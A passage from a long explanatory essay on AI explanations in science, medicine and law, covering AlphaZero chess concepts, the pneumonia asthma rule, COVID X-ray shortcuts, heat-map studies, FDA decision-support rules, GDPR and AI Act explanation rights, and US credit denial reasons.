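All four improved, and together they went from 25% to 47%. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, which would be highly significant. But the players improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two. If each concept counts as one observation, an average gain of 0.85 with this split implies a standard error of at least 0.3, so the evidence is weaker than the published figure suggests. If gains and losses were equally likely, the ten concepts that changed would split 8 to 2 or more unevenly about 11% of the time. Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept.

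It is also unclear what caused the improvement. The puzzles in the final test may have been easier, although Schut and colleagues assigned puzzles to the two tests at random. The players may also have simply learned to look for stranger moves, but Schut and colleagues think such experienced players already look for unusual ideas. The researchers had also trained the student network on random positions, so they could separate the effect of a concept from the effect of seeing AlphaZero play well. They had no such comparison for the grandmasters. A larger study could show half the players random positions from AlphaZero's games and test everyone on the same puzzles.

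It is also uncertain whether AlphaZero relies on the new directions when it chooses a move. In the study's preprint, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) tested the effect of changing the network's activity only for concepts that people had already labelled.

If the players did learn the concepts, they learned them as skills. They could solve new puzzles, which is some evidence of understanding, since an unseen position is a kind of what-if question. One player called an idea useful but "not natural". However, neither the players nor the researchers could define a concept precisely, and Schut and colleagues warn that their own descriptions may miss some of its depth. A chess player can still win with such a concept, but a scientist with a similar feel for proteins could not publish it as an explanation or tell colleagues exactly what to test, even if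 it led to better guesses.

The grandmasters also had good reason to trust the concepts they learned from AlphaZero, because its results show that it plays better than they do. Scientists usually have no such assurance about an unfamiliar concept in a network. They would need to test it in the world before teaching it to anyone, since the network might be wrong, as Walrus sometimes is about fluids.

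## Explanation and evidence in medicine

A pattern in a trained model can be real and still endanger patients. The standard example is the pneumonia study that Sullivan discusses, in which patients with asthma had a low risk of dying only because of the care they received. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes what went wrong and how a readable model later revealed more mistakes of the same kind.

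### The asthma rule

In the mid-1990s a large American project compared ways of predicting which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. The AUC is the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor, so random guessing scores 0.5.

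The researchers nevertheless decided that the networks were too risky to use on patients. A less accurate method that produced readable rules had learned that asthma lowered the risk, because hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care.

To see why the rule was dangerous, suppose that 10% of pneumonia patients without asthma die, and that 5% of those with asthma die when given intensive care but 25% would die if sent home. Hospital records would show the 5% but not the 25%, so a model fitted to them would rank asthmatic patients as the safest and recommend sending them home. A test set from the same hospitals would not expose the mistake, because those asthmatic patients received intensive care too. The model correctly predicts outcomes under existing care, but a doctor deciding whether to send a patient home needs to know what would happen without intensive care.

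Caruana and colleagues reason that the networks must have learned the rule too, because they were trained on the same data, but nobody found it in the networks. The researchers knew several ways to correct it, such as leaving asthma out of the inputs, but they could not tell what else needed correcting. For example, if pregnant women also received unusually intensive treatment, a network might have learned to recommend sending them home. Logistic regression had made the same mistake about asthma, but the researchers could fix it by changing one weight.

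About twenty years later, Caruana and colleagues went back to data on 14,199 of these patients. They used a readable model of the form

g(E[y]) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Here E[y] is the predicted probability of death, g converts it to log odds, and β₀ is a baseline. Each fⱼ is a curve showing how one fact about the patient, such as age, raises or lowers the risk. Each fᵢⱼ does the same for a pair of facts, and the model uses only ten pairs. A doctor can look at every curve. The model's AUC was 0.857, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.846 for a random forest, which combines many decision trees.

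The new model had learned the asthma pattern again. In its curves, chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also seemed to lower the risk, probably because these patients get care sooner too. Nobody had noticed these two patterns in the 1990s. Caruana later said in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* that the original network had probably also learned the chest pain pattern. If so, the researchers had been right to worry about mistakes they couldn't see.

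A readable model exposes such a pattern only to someone who knows enough medicine to find it odd. The asthma rule stood out because it contradicted what doctors believe, and an equally misleading pattern that sounded plausible might have gone unnoticed. The reader also has to decide what to do about the pattern. *Interpretability, Then What?* (2022) calls its own repair of the asthma term conservative, because one could argue that asthma should raise the risk. *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* (2018) suggests retraining the model with added information about the patients' care, after which it would probably show that asthma by itself increases the risk. That would work only if the records included enough asthmatic patients who did not get intensive care.

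Whether the pattern needs repair depends on what the model is used for. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, points out that the unrepaired model is a good one for health insurers, who want to know what will happen to patients under the care that hospitals already provide.

### X-ray networks that recognised the source

Networks can also predict a diagnosis from things that, unlike asthma, have nothing to do with the patient's health. Early in the pandemic, several groups reported networks that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays very accurately. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) trained networks in the same way to find out what they relied on.

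Their training data, like that of the earlier groups, combined two collections. The X-rays without COVID-19 came from a single American hospital, while the 408 with COVID-19 came from scientific publications and websites. The networks could therefore use any systematic difference between the collections to predict the diagnosis. On X-rays from a hospital system in Spain, they lost half of their predictive performance. Networks trained on the Spanish images, which DeGrave and colleagues had expected to be less misleading, also did much worse on the first dataset.

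Saliency maps suggested why. They sometimes highlighted the lungs, but also the corners of the image and the letters that mark the patient's left or right side, which looked different in the two collections. DeGrave and colleagues then tested the maps by swapping the letters between an image with COVID-19 and one without. The predicted log odds of COVID-19 fell by 5.63 for the first image and rose by 13.85 for the second, multiplying the second image's odds by about a million. Swapping random patches of the same size rarely had such a large effect. Moving the shoulders to the top corners of an image, where they tended to be in the COVID-19 collection, also raised the predicted odds.

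Testing at a new hospital revealed much of the problem here, but it would not always do so. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could tell a patient's sex, and which way the X-ray beam had passed through the chest, at new hospitals as well as old ones. If hospitals everywhere tended to X-ray sicker patients from the front, a network that relied on the beam's direction could do well in every test without recognising the disease. They conclude that signs of COVID-19 accounted for only a minority of their networks' performance, and that developers should have to use explanation methods before a model reaches patients.

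### Treatments that work for unknown reasons

Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before pharmacologists discovered how it relieves pain. The philosopher Alex John London uses such cases to argue that accuracy matters more than explanation. *"Just" accuracy?* quotes his remark that "decisions that are atheoretic, associationist, and opaque are commonplace in medicine." If patients are no worse off when a doctor can't explain how a drug works, London sees no reason to hold a computer to a stricter standard, provided good evidence shows that the computer is accurate.

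Medical history also supports London's argument, because treatments based on plausible explanations have killed people. In the 1980s, many doctors gave heart attack survivors drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats. The treatment made sense, since those heartbeats were a sign of danger and the drugs did suppress them. But when researchers later compared two of the drugs with a placebo in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, the death rate was more than twice as high among the patients who took the drugs.

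But researchers tested aspirin by giving it to people and seeing what happened, whereas they tested the pneumonia networks on old patient records. London's comparison works best for AI systems that researchers have tested as they would test a drug, by randomly assigning patients to care with or without the system.

Such a trial now exists for breast cancer screening, with about 106,000 Swedish women. For half of them, an AI system scored each mammogram to help decide whether one radiologist or two should read it. For the other half, two radiologists read each mammogram without AI. Gommers and colleagues reported the full results in *The Lancet* in January 2026. Screening with AI detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it, and caused no more false alarms. Cancers that appeared between screenings were 12% less common with AI, but that difference was not statistically significant.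 According to ecancer, interim results had also shown that AI reduced the radiologists' reading work by 44%.

Nobody needed to understand the network's calculations to obtain these results. Research on explaining such networks is much less advanced. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Mammography* (2026) reviewed 14 studies of explanation methods and found none that tested how the explanations affected radiologists or their work. A hospital choosing a screening system today would learn far more from the trial than from any heat map.

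### What a trial leaves open

Randomisation makes the two groups in a trial comparable with each other, but not with women in another country. To predict the benefit elsewhere, researchers have to know what it depends on. If the women fall into groups g, the average benefit is

average benefit = Σ P(g) × benefit(g)

where P(g) is the share of women in group g. Suppose an AI system finds 10 extra cancers per 10,000 women with dense breast tissue and 2 per 10,000 among other women. If half the women in the trial have dense tissue, the average benefit is 6. In a country where only a fifth do, it would be 3.6. Anyone who knew that density mattered could work this out in advance, but the average from the trial would not be enough.

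The same formula shows how a trial can hide harm. If a pneumonia model improved care for most patients but sent asthmatic ones home, the average death rate might still fall. Researchers would find the problem only if they looked at asthmatic patients separately, and they would need a reason to do so. A trial also tests one version of a system with one set of equipment, so a software update or a new scanner could change the result. The British navy had a similar problem when it replaced lemons with limes without knowing what in the lemons prevented scurvy.

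A hospital can reduce this uncertainty without an explanation of the system by first testing it on the hospital's own patients. Such a test would have caught much of the trouble with the COVID-19 networks, but not the asthma rule, because the new hospital would probably have sent its asthmatic patients to intensive care as well.

Other objections to London concern what doctors owe patients. *"Just" accuracy?* argues that when AI helps allocate scarce medical resources, a fair procedure requires explanations as well as accurate predictions. For example, a patient who doesn't get a transplant can hardly dispute the decision without knowing the reasons for it. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* (2026) raises a similar concern about decisions to stop treatment, since poor communication of the reasons is already a major cause of disputes. It also considers the reply that a more accurate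 prediction may be worth the loss of transparency.

*AI in Cardiac Imaging* concedes that doctors often rationalise their decisions afterwards, but notes that patients can at least question a doctor about a decision. This is a good reason for somebody to give the patient an explanation, but it does not show that the explanation has to describe a network's internal workings. For many patients, a counterfactual might be more useful.

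### Heat maps compared with radiologists

Most explanations that doctors see with medical images are heat maps. Saporta, Gui and colleagues (2021), in *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation*, tested whether seven methods highlighted the right part of a chest X-ray. Two radiologists outlined each abnormality. The overlap between their outline B and the highlighted area A is

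|A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

or the area that both include divided by the area that either includes. A separate group of radiologists drew outlines too, since even experts don't agree perfectly.

The best method overall was Grad-CAM, which calculates gradients for one of the network's last layers. Averaged over ten kinds of finding, its overlap with the correct outlines was 26.6% lower than that of the second group of radiologists. The point it highlighted most strongly fell inside the correct outline 29.4% less often than the point the radiologists chose. It did worst on lung lesions, with 76.2% less overlap, and generally did worse on small or complicated shapes. It did better than the radiologists on two findings, including consolidation, in which fluid or other material fills part of the lung.

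The results for support devices, such as tubes and pacemakers, are the most puzzling. The network detected them very well, with an AUC of 0.969, yet the heat map's most strongly highlighted point was on the device only 36% of the time. Either the heat map failed to show what the network used, or the network used something other than the device. Saporta and colleagues acknowledge they can't tell which.

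A heat map's agreement with radiologists is a poor measure of its faithfulness to the network. A heat map that correctly showed a COVID-19 network relying on a letter in the corner of the image would score close to zero. But a doctor who assumes the highlighted area shows where the disease is will often be misled, whether the heat map or the network is at fault.

### Whether explanations improve diagnoses

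Explanations would be most valuable if they helped clinicians notice when a model was wrong. *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (Jabbour et al., 2023) tested this by giving clinicians predictions from deliberately biased models. The Hospitalist reports that the participants, who worked in 13 American states, included doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. They reviewed nine fictional or anonymised cases of acute respiratory failure and decided whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. The researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see heat maps with the predictions and 231 to see the predictions alone.

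Without any AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time.

| What clinicians saw | Change in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Standard predictions | +2.9 |
| Standard predictions with explanations | +4.4 |
| Biased predictions | −11.3 |
| Biased predictions with explanations | −9.1 |

Explanations recovered about two of the eleven points lost to the biased models, a difference that was not statistically significant. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the heat maps highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. Bone density is a clue to a patient's age, but it is not a sign of pneumonia. A clinician who understood the heat map should have distrusted the prediction, but most clinicians apparently didn't make the connection.

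These clinicians were answering a survey and might have been more careful with real patients, though later studies give little reason to expect it. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of medical images. Of the studies that measured each outcome directly, 73% found that explanations increased trust and 68% found that they improved decisions. Only six directly measured safety, for instance by including cases that the model got wrong, and just two of those found a benefit. In one, clinicians accepted the model's classification in 86% of the deliberately misclassified cases.

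Many of the positive results are weak evidence. Ten or fewer clinicians took part in 65% of the studies, and Ud Din and colleagues rated about 60% of the studies as having a high risk of bias. Some studies also compared clinicians who had both AI predictions and explanations with clinicians who had neither, so the benefit may have come from the predictions. A study of 35 neurosurgeons tested predictions with and without explanations. The neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans and were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with the AI's predictions, and 88.5% with predictions and heat maps. The improvement from adding heat maps was not statistically significant.

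In the review's only real-time test in a working hospital, 45 emergency doctors received AI predictions with heat maps while treating patients. The model was very accurate, but the doctors did not change their diagnoses. In another study, 28 clinicians diagnosing breast cancer found more elaborate explanations harder to understand and made worse diagnoses when given them.

A study's choice of test cases can easily improve its results. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* (2024) included only cases in which the AI's advice was correct, a limitation it acknowledges. In such an experiment, anyone who follows every recommendation gets a perfect score, so an explanation that only makes people more compliant will seem to improve their judgement.

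### The "false hope" criticism

Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam had predicted much of this in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (2021). They argue that current methods cannot reassure a doctor about an individual decision. A heat map may highlight part of a lung without showing whether the network responded to fluid, the edge of the heart or a meaningless texture. Doctors tend to assume that it responded to whatever they would have looked for. Ghassemi and colleagues would rather protect patients by testing models thoroughly on varied populations, though they accept that explanations can help developers find faults.

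DeGrave and colleagues' results are the best argument against relying on testing alone, since a shortcut that works at every hospital will pass every test of accuracy. But their example also fits the criticism, because the researchers found the shortcuts by comparing many images, suspecting a particular fault and altering the X-rays to check for it. A doctor with one patient and one heat map cannot do any of this.

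Readable models avoid the criticism more fully, as Rudin would expect. The pneumonia model's asthma curve is part of the calculation, so nobody has to guess how the model used that information. This reply applies better to predictions from medical records than to images, because nobody has an image model that people can read all the way through.

Heat maps may also be a bad kind of explanation. Ud Din and colleagues found more encouraging results for explanations that show clinicians similar cases, which raised accuracy from 78.8% to 80.9% in one study. Both studies that found a safety benefit tested systems designed to discourage quick agreement, in one case by presenting contrasting explanations. Such designs deserve larger trials with many cases where the model is wrong. The evidence that explanations help researchers find faults in a model is currently much stronger than the evidence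 that they help doctors decide when to overrule it.

### When American rules require a basis that clinicians can review

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including many kinds of software. A law passed in 2016 exempts decision-support software that meets four conditions, which FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) interprets:

- The software does not analyse medical images, or signals from sensors and laboratory instruments.
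- It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's symptoms or published guidelines.
- It gives recommendations to a health professional without replacing that person's judgement.
- It enables the professional to review the basis for the recommendations independently, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

Software that fails any condition is still legal, but it counts as a device, and FDA can require its maker to obtain clearance or approval before selling it. A network that reads X-rays or mammograms fails the first condition, so it is a device however well its makers explain it. A model like the one for pneumonia, which uses facts from a patient's record, might qualify for the exemption if doctors could review its reasoning.

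To meet the fourth condition, FDA recommends that makers state what the software is for and which inputs it uses. They should describe in plain language how the algorithm works, what data they developed it on and how well it performed in clinical studies. The software should also give relevant information about the individual patient, including anything missing from the record. These recommendations apply however complex the software is, and even if its workings are a trade secret. FDA doesn't ask anyone to trace the calculation through a network's weights.

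In one of FDA's examples, an algorithm trained on 100,000 cases from ten clinics suggests follow-up options after a mammogram, using the radiologist's report instead of the image. Its maker explains its purpose and summarises its performance, but the software fails the fourth condition because doctors can't see which information it took from the record or which variables most influenced the recommendation. They also don't know enough about the patients in the data to judge whether the results apply to their own. FDA is asking for both an explanation of the recommendation and evidence that the algorithm works, which people in this debate tend to treat as competing.

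FDA issued the current version on 6 January 2026 and corrected it slightly on 29 January. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, report that the agency's commissioner presented the revision as a way to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation", and that FDA did not ask for public comment first. One change relaxes the third condition. FDA will not enforce the device rules against software that gives a single recommendation, as long as only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

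Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) explains that FDA moved its restriction on software for time-critical decisions from the third condition to the fourth. Such software still cannot qualify, now on the ground that a clinician has no time to review the basis for its recommendations. FDA has not said exactly which decisions are time-critical. This could matter for a pneumonia model, since an emergency doctor may have to decide quickly whether to admit a patient.

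FDA bases this restriction on automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a computer's suggestion, which it says is stronger when people are in a hurry. Jabbour and colleagues' experiment suggests that time is only part of the problem. The clinicians were not treating an emergency and could see heat maps that pointed to irrelevant features, but the biased predictions still misled them. A clinician who can review a recommendation, as the fourth condition requires, may still miss a mistake in it.

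In 2024, the FDA and the Canadian and British regulators published separate transparency principles for devices that use machine learning. Under these principles, makers should tell users about a device's intended use, development, performance and limitations, and explain its logic "when available". The principles are not binding, and that qualifier allows for networks whose logic nobody can yet describe. The maker of an opaque network can follow the principles by disclosing how it was tested and where it is likely to fail.

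## What the law requires by way of explanation

The FDA's rules on medical software are meant to let a clinician review a recommendation. Laws on lending, employment and sentencing focus more on the person a decision affects, who usually can't choose the model, test it or look inside it. That person may want a causal account of how the model reached its output, or a justification, meaning reasons the decision was acceptable. "You got a low score because you moved house last year" is a causal account, but it doesn't show that lenders should refuse people who have just moved.

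### Four reasons for requiring an explanation

People who want to contest a decision need to know which facts led to it, which requires only a partial causal account. An applicant who learns that a lender refused her because of an old debt can reply that she has repaid it, or that a debt that old shouldn't count. If she makes the second reply, the lender has to justify counting it, and more detail about the model won't help.

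Correcting data requires less explanation, because anyone can compare a payslip with the income a lender has on file without knowing what the model did with it. They need a causal explanation only to find out whether a mistake affected the result, or whether the program itself made one.

Checking whether a decision was legal can require either kind of explanation. If a law forbids lenders to consider race, investigators have to find out whether the model used race or something that stands in for it. If a law forbids rules that disadvantage one group without good reason, investigators need the approval rates for thousands of applicants and the lender's reasons for the rule, which an account of one refusal doesn't include.

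Explanations can also help a bank or its regulator oversee a model the bank uses. Most of what they need to know, such as where the model tends to fail, comes from testing. A causal account is useful for faults that tests miss, like the asthma rule, though someone still has to justify using the model at all.

### The dispute over a European right to an explanation

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, restricts decisions about people that computers make without human involvement. Article 22 covers decisions with legal or similarly serious effects, such as an automatic refusal of credit. An organisation may make these decisions only if they are necessary for a contract, a law authorises them or the person explicitly consents. When it relies on a contract or on consent, it must let the person ask for human intervention, give their point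 of view and contest the decision. Article 15 also entitles the person to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

Neither article mentions an explanation. The word appears in recital 71, which is part of the preamble and isn't binding by itself. In 2016 Bryce Goodman and Seth Flaxman wrote that the regulation would create a right to explanation. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi replied the following year that no such right existed. On their reading, people could get a general description of how a system works, but not the reasons for a particular decision. Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles answered that information is meaningful only if it helps people exercise their other rights.

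The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) first had to settle who makes the decision when one company calculates a score and another acts on it. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA case, a lender had refused someone a loan after a poor score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA described its method in general terms but kept the details secret, and argued that only the lender had made a decision. Boardman's *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions* explains that the court held that an agency makes an automated decision itself when lenders rely heavily on its score. Otherwise the applicant could have had no one to get an explanation from, since the agency said it had decided nothing and the lender didn't know how the score was calculated. Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* adds that the court read Article 22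 as a prohibition in principle, so it protects people who have never invoked it.

The CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) settled much of the older dispute. A mobile phone company had refused a woman, CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her too great a risk. When she asked for the reasons, the agency told her it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight. It also sent her a score that indicated very good credit, which was hard to reconcile with the refusal.

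The CJEU held that Article 15 gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of both the mechanism and its result, because they can't effectively contest a decision they don't understand. The explanation has to describe the procedure and principles "actually applied", which in interpretability terms means it has to be faithful. It also has to be concise and easy to understand, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is sufficient. A company can't use the complexity of its system as an excuse for not meeting these requirements.

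The CJEU also suggested that the Austrian court could find it sufficient to tell CK how far different personal data would have led to a different result. This is close to a counterfactual explanation, although the CJEU did not say it would be enough in every case.

An expert appointed by the Austrian court had wanted CK to get much more: the formula, the value she received for each factor, the ranges of data that received the same value, and a list of scores calculated in the same way over the surrounding year. With these, she could have checked whether the agency's explanation was true. The CJEU's standard mainly concerns whether a person can understand the explanation, and the judgment does not oblige a company to give that person the means to verify it.

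Companies often object that such details are trade secrets. The CJEU ruled that they must then give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. Austria could not keep its general rule against access that would reveal a trade secret, because the authority or court must weigh the interests in each case. Under this procedure, an expert could check an explanation against the formula while the applicant sees only the explanation. That is feasible for a simple scoring formula, but the CJEU gave no guidance on checking an explanation of a network with billions of weights.

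The rules may still change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 as part of a data package that Tech Policy Press considers more consequential than the recent amendments to the AI Act.

### Articles 13 and 86 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, adds two duties for systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that assess loan applications (Euronews, 2025). Article 13 requires developers to make these systems transparent enough for the organisations that use them to interpret the output. Developers must also supply instructions that cover accuracy, known risks and, where applicable, what the system can provide to help explain its output. In the loan example, this explanation goes to the bank to help it oversee the system, not to the bank's customers.

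Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people seriously affected by a decision based on a high-risk system the right to ask for a clear explanation of the system's role and "the main elements of the decision taken". This applies even if an employee made the final decision, whereas Article 22 of the GDPR covers only decisions that are fully automated or rely heavily on an automated score. The main elements of a decision can include the employee's own reasons, so Article 86 comes a little closer to requiring a justification. But it does not require anyone to defend the weight a model gives to a factor, and it applies only where no other EU law already provides the same right.

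In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* postponed Article 13, which had been due to apply to lending systems from 2 August 2026. Article 13 will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems for uses such as lending and hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to those that are part of certain regulated products. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* calls this perhaps the most significant of the changes. The regulation does not amend Article 86, and the law firm Steptoe notes that obligations the regulation doesn't specifically address keep their original dates, so Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026.

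The right to an explanation in Article 86 may not help many people yet. The regulation also amended a provision under which the Act covers high-risk systems already on the market before the postponed rules begin only if their design changes significantly after that. Read literally, this exempts the lending systems that banks use today from Article 86 as well as from the postponed rules. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design doesn't change.

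The AI Act does not cover most scientific models. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the Act's exemption for AI systems developed and used solely for scientific research. The Act does not require an explanation from a biologist who uses a network to look for hypotheses, though other biologists may expect one.

### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

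Since the 1970s, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act has required American lenders to give reasons when they deny credit, whether a person or a computer made the decision. A lender must notify the applicant within 30 days of receiving a complete application. Stating that the applicant failed to reach the qualifying score isn't enough.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which writes the detailed rules, interprets this duty in its *Comment for 1002.9*. The reasons must accurately describe factors that the lender considered or scored, and the lender may not leave out a principal reason. But the lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. For example, it may give "length of residence" as a reason without saying that the residence was too short. The rules do not set a number of reasons, though the CFPB thinks that more than four are unlikely to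 help.

The requirement to name the factors actually scored is hard to meet when a lender uses an opaque model. Some ways of calculating Shapley values assign importance to inputs the model ignores, so a lender that took its reasons from those values could give an applicant a reason that played no part in the decision.

In 2022 the CFPB issued guidance on complex algorithms, stating that a lender can't escape the duty because its technology is too complicated to understand. A second document in 2023 dealt with lenders that just tick the nearest reason on a sample form. The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both as withdrawn on 12 May 2025, the date of its *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025). *Consumer Financial Protection Act*, from the consumer law organisation NCLC, counts 67 withdrawn documents and points out that the notice contains no criticism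 of their content.

The duty is unchanged for lenders with opaque networks, but the CFPB no longer has guidance in force that specifically rules out complexity as an excuse. Its *Appendix C to Part 1002* still warns against ticking the closest listed reason. A lender that considers only references from banks, for example, has to write "insufficient bank references", not "insufficient credit references".

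A CFPB rule from April 2026 matters more for justification. According to Orrick's *CFPB finalizes amendments to Regulation B, eliminating disparate-impact liability provisions* (2026), the rule, which took effect on 21 July, removes the Regulation B provisions that supported claims of disparate impact, in which a neutral-looking policy harms one group more than others. The duty to give reasons is not among the three main changes. Lenders still have to name the factors behind a refusal, but applicants will find it harder to make lenders justify a factor that excludes one group more often.

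### Secret scores and due process

When an American public body relies on a score, the person affected can also invoke the constitutional right to due process. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Eric Loomis challenged his six-year prison sentence in Wisconsin. The judge had referred to his high scores from COMPAS, the secret system that Rudin criticises. Loomis argued that he couldn't dispute the scores' accuracy because the company wouldn't reveal how it weighed the factors.

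The Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled against Loomis, reasoning that he could check the answers and public records that went into the scores and that the judge had other reasons for the sentence. But it also ruled that such scores must not determine a sentence, and it required reports containing them to warn judges about their limitations. The warnings must say that the formula is secret and that some studies have questioned whether it rates too many minority offenders as high-risk. In a separate opinion, Justice Shirley Abrahamson wrote that the court's lack of understanding of COMPAS had been a significant problem.

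Teachers in Houston did better in *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017). The school district rated them partly with a private company's secret program, which calculated scores from their students' test results. Teachers could lose their jobs over a bad score. The district did not check the scores, and teachers could not reproduce them. Even a known mistake was difficult to correct, because the district would have had to rerun the analysis for everyone, which could have changed other teachers' scores.

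A federal judge let the teachers' due process claim go to trial. The judge rejected their separate argument that the scores measured teaching too poorly to be a rational basis for decisions, because the Constitution allows governments to use imprecise measures. The district then settled and agreed not to dismiss teachers based on scores the teachers couldn't verify.

The two cases differ partly in how much depended on the score. A complex formula would not have helped CK, who could not have understood it, but the teachers needed theirs so that an expert could recalculate the scores. Neither American court required anyone to show that the formula weighed the right things.

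### One refusal under each set of rules

Suppose Anna applies for a loan and the lender's program scores her on four factors. She gets one point for every 1,000 euros or dollars of income, 60 points minus one for every 1,000 of debt, ten points for each year at her address, and up to 60 points for not having applied for credit recently. She needs 200 points and gets 180.

| Factor | Anna | Anna's points | Average of those who barely passed | Average of all applicants |
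|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 50,000 | 50 | 54 | 75 |
| Existing debts | 20,000 | 40 | 46 | 52 |
| Years at address | 3 | 30 | 45 | 38 |
| Recent applications for credit | None | 60 | 57 | 50 |
| Total | | 180 | 202 | 215 |

In the United States, the lender would have to send Anna its principal reasons. The CFPB accepts several ways of choosing them. If the lender compares Anna with applicants who barely passed, her largest shortfalls are in years at her address (15 points), debts (6) and income (4). If it compares her with all applicants, they are in income (25), debts (12) and years at her address (8). A lender that gave two reasons could therefore name her debts and either her income or her years at her address. When a score is a sum like this one, the shortfalls are Shapley values with the sign reversed, and the comparison groups are the baselines.

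The notice could be as short as "Length of residence; amount of existing debts". It need not mention the three years or the missing 20 points. The lender could not tick "excessive obligations in relation to income" on the CFPB's sample form, because this program scores debts and income separately. If the lender had also used a score from a credit agency, it would have to disclose that score and the main factors behind it, and would still have to give its own reasons.

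In the European Union, Anna could ask for an explanation under the GDPR if the decision was fully automated. A reply along these lines would probably be enough:

> We gave you points for your income, debts, time at your address and recent applications for credit. You had 180 points and needed 200. We would have approved the loan if your income had been €70,000, or if you had had no debts.

She could also ask for a copy of her data, correct any errors and have a person reconsider the decision. The CJEU objected to complex formulas, so an explanation that included this simple one might also be acceptable.

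If an employee made the decision after considering the score along with other factors, Anna would have to rely on different rules. If the Act covers the lender's system, Article 86 would require the lender to explain what part the score played and what else the employee considered. A 2023 directive on consumer credit, which EU countries were due to apply from 20 November 2026, may be more useful to her. It lets borrowers ask for a clear explanation and a human review whenever automated processing contributed to a credit assessment.

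If the lender replaced its points with a neural network, it would still have all these duties, but it could no longer read the reasons from a column of points. It would have to estimate them with one of the methods for explaining networks. With either system, the explanation given to Anna would not have to show that people who have lived at the same address for longer are more likely to repay.

### The case for counterfactuals

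The CJEU's suggestion resembles a 2017 proposal by Wachter, Mittelstadt and Chris Russell. They argued that a counterfactual can help people understand a decision, contest it and find out what to change. A company can give one without revealing how its model works, which avoids most disputes over trade secrets. Wachter and Mittelstadt had just denied that the GDPR contained a right to explanation, and they presented counterfactuals as something companies could offer whether or not the law required it.

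If Anna already earns €70,000, the counterfactual about income shows her that the lender has the wrong figure. If she earns €50,000, it shows her how much more she would need to earn to get the loan. An expert with access to the model could also test the counterfactual by entering the higher income and seeing whether the answer changed.

But people can rarely change one fact about themselves without changing others. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan discuss this problem in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2020). Suppose Anna finds a job that pays €70,000 in another city. She gains 20 points for income but loses 30 for moving, so following the lender's statement lowers her score to 170, even though the statement was true of the lender's model. The lender might also replace the model before she applies again.

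Counterfactuals are even less useful for detecting discrimination, as Wachter and colleagues acknowledge. If points for time at an address exclude many recent immigrants who would have repaid, nobody could discover that from Anna's explanation. Discovering it would require records of many applicants, including how reliably people in different groups repaid their loans.

### Why a description does not justify a decision

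Selbst and Barocas make the general form of this argument in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines* (2018). They distinguish inscrutable models, which people can't follow, from nonintuitive models, which people can follow without seeing why the rules make sense. Methods for explaining models and most of the legal duties address inscrutability, so a person can receive an accurate description of a rule and still not know whether it is a good one.

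Under the CFPB's interpretation, for example, a lender that scores the age of an applicant's car has to disclose "age of automobile", even if the applicant cannot see how it relates to creditworthiness. The applicant then knows the true reason, but cannot tell whether old cars really predict missed payments, whether the pattern was an accident of the data, or whether the lender is penalising people for being poor.

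People tend to fill this gap with a story, such as that people with old cars face sudden repair bills. Selbst and Barocas warn against relying on such intuitions, because a plausible story can be false and a valid pattern may have no obvious story. They would rather have developers document how they built a model, including what they chose to predict, what data they used and which alternatives they rejected. Even a full understanding of the model's weights would not reveal those choices.

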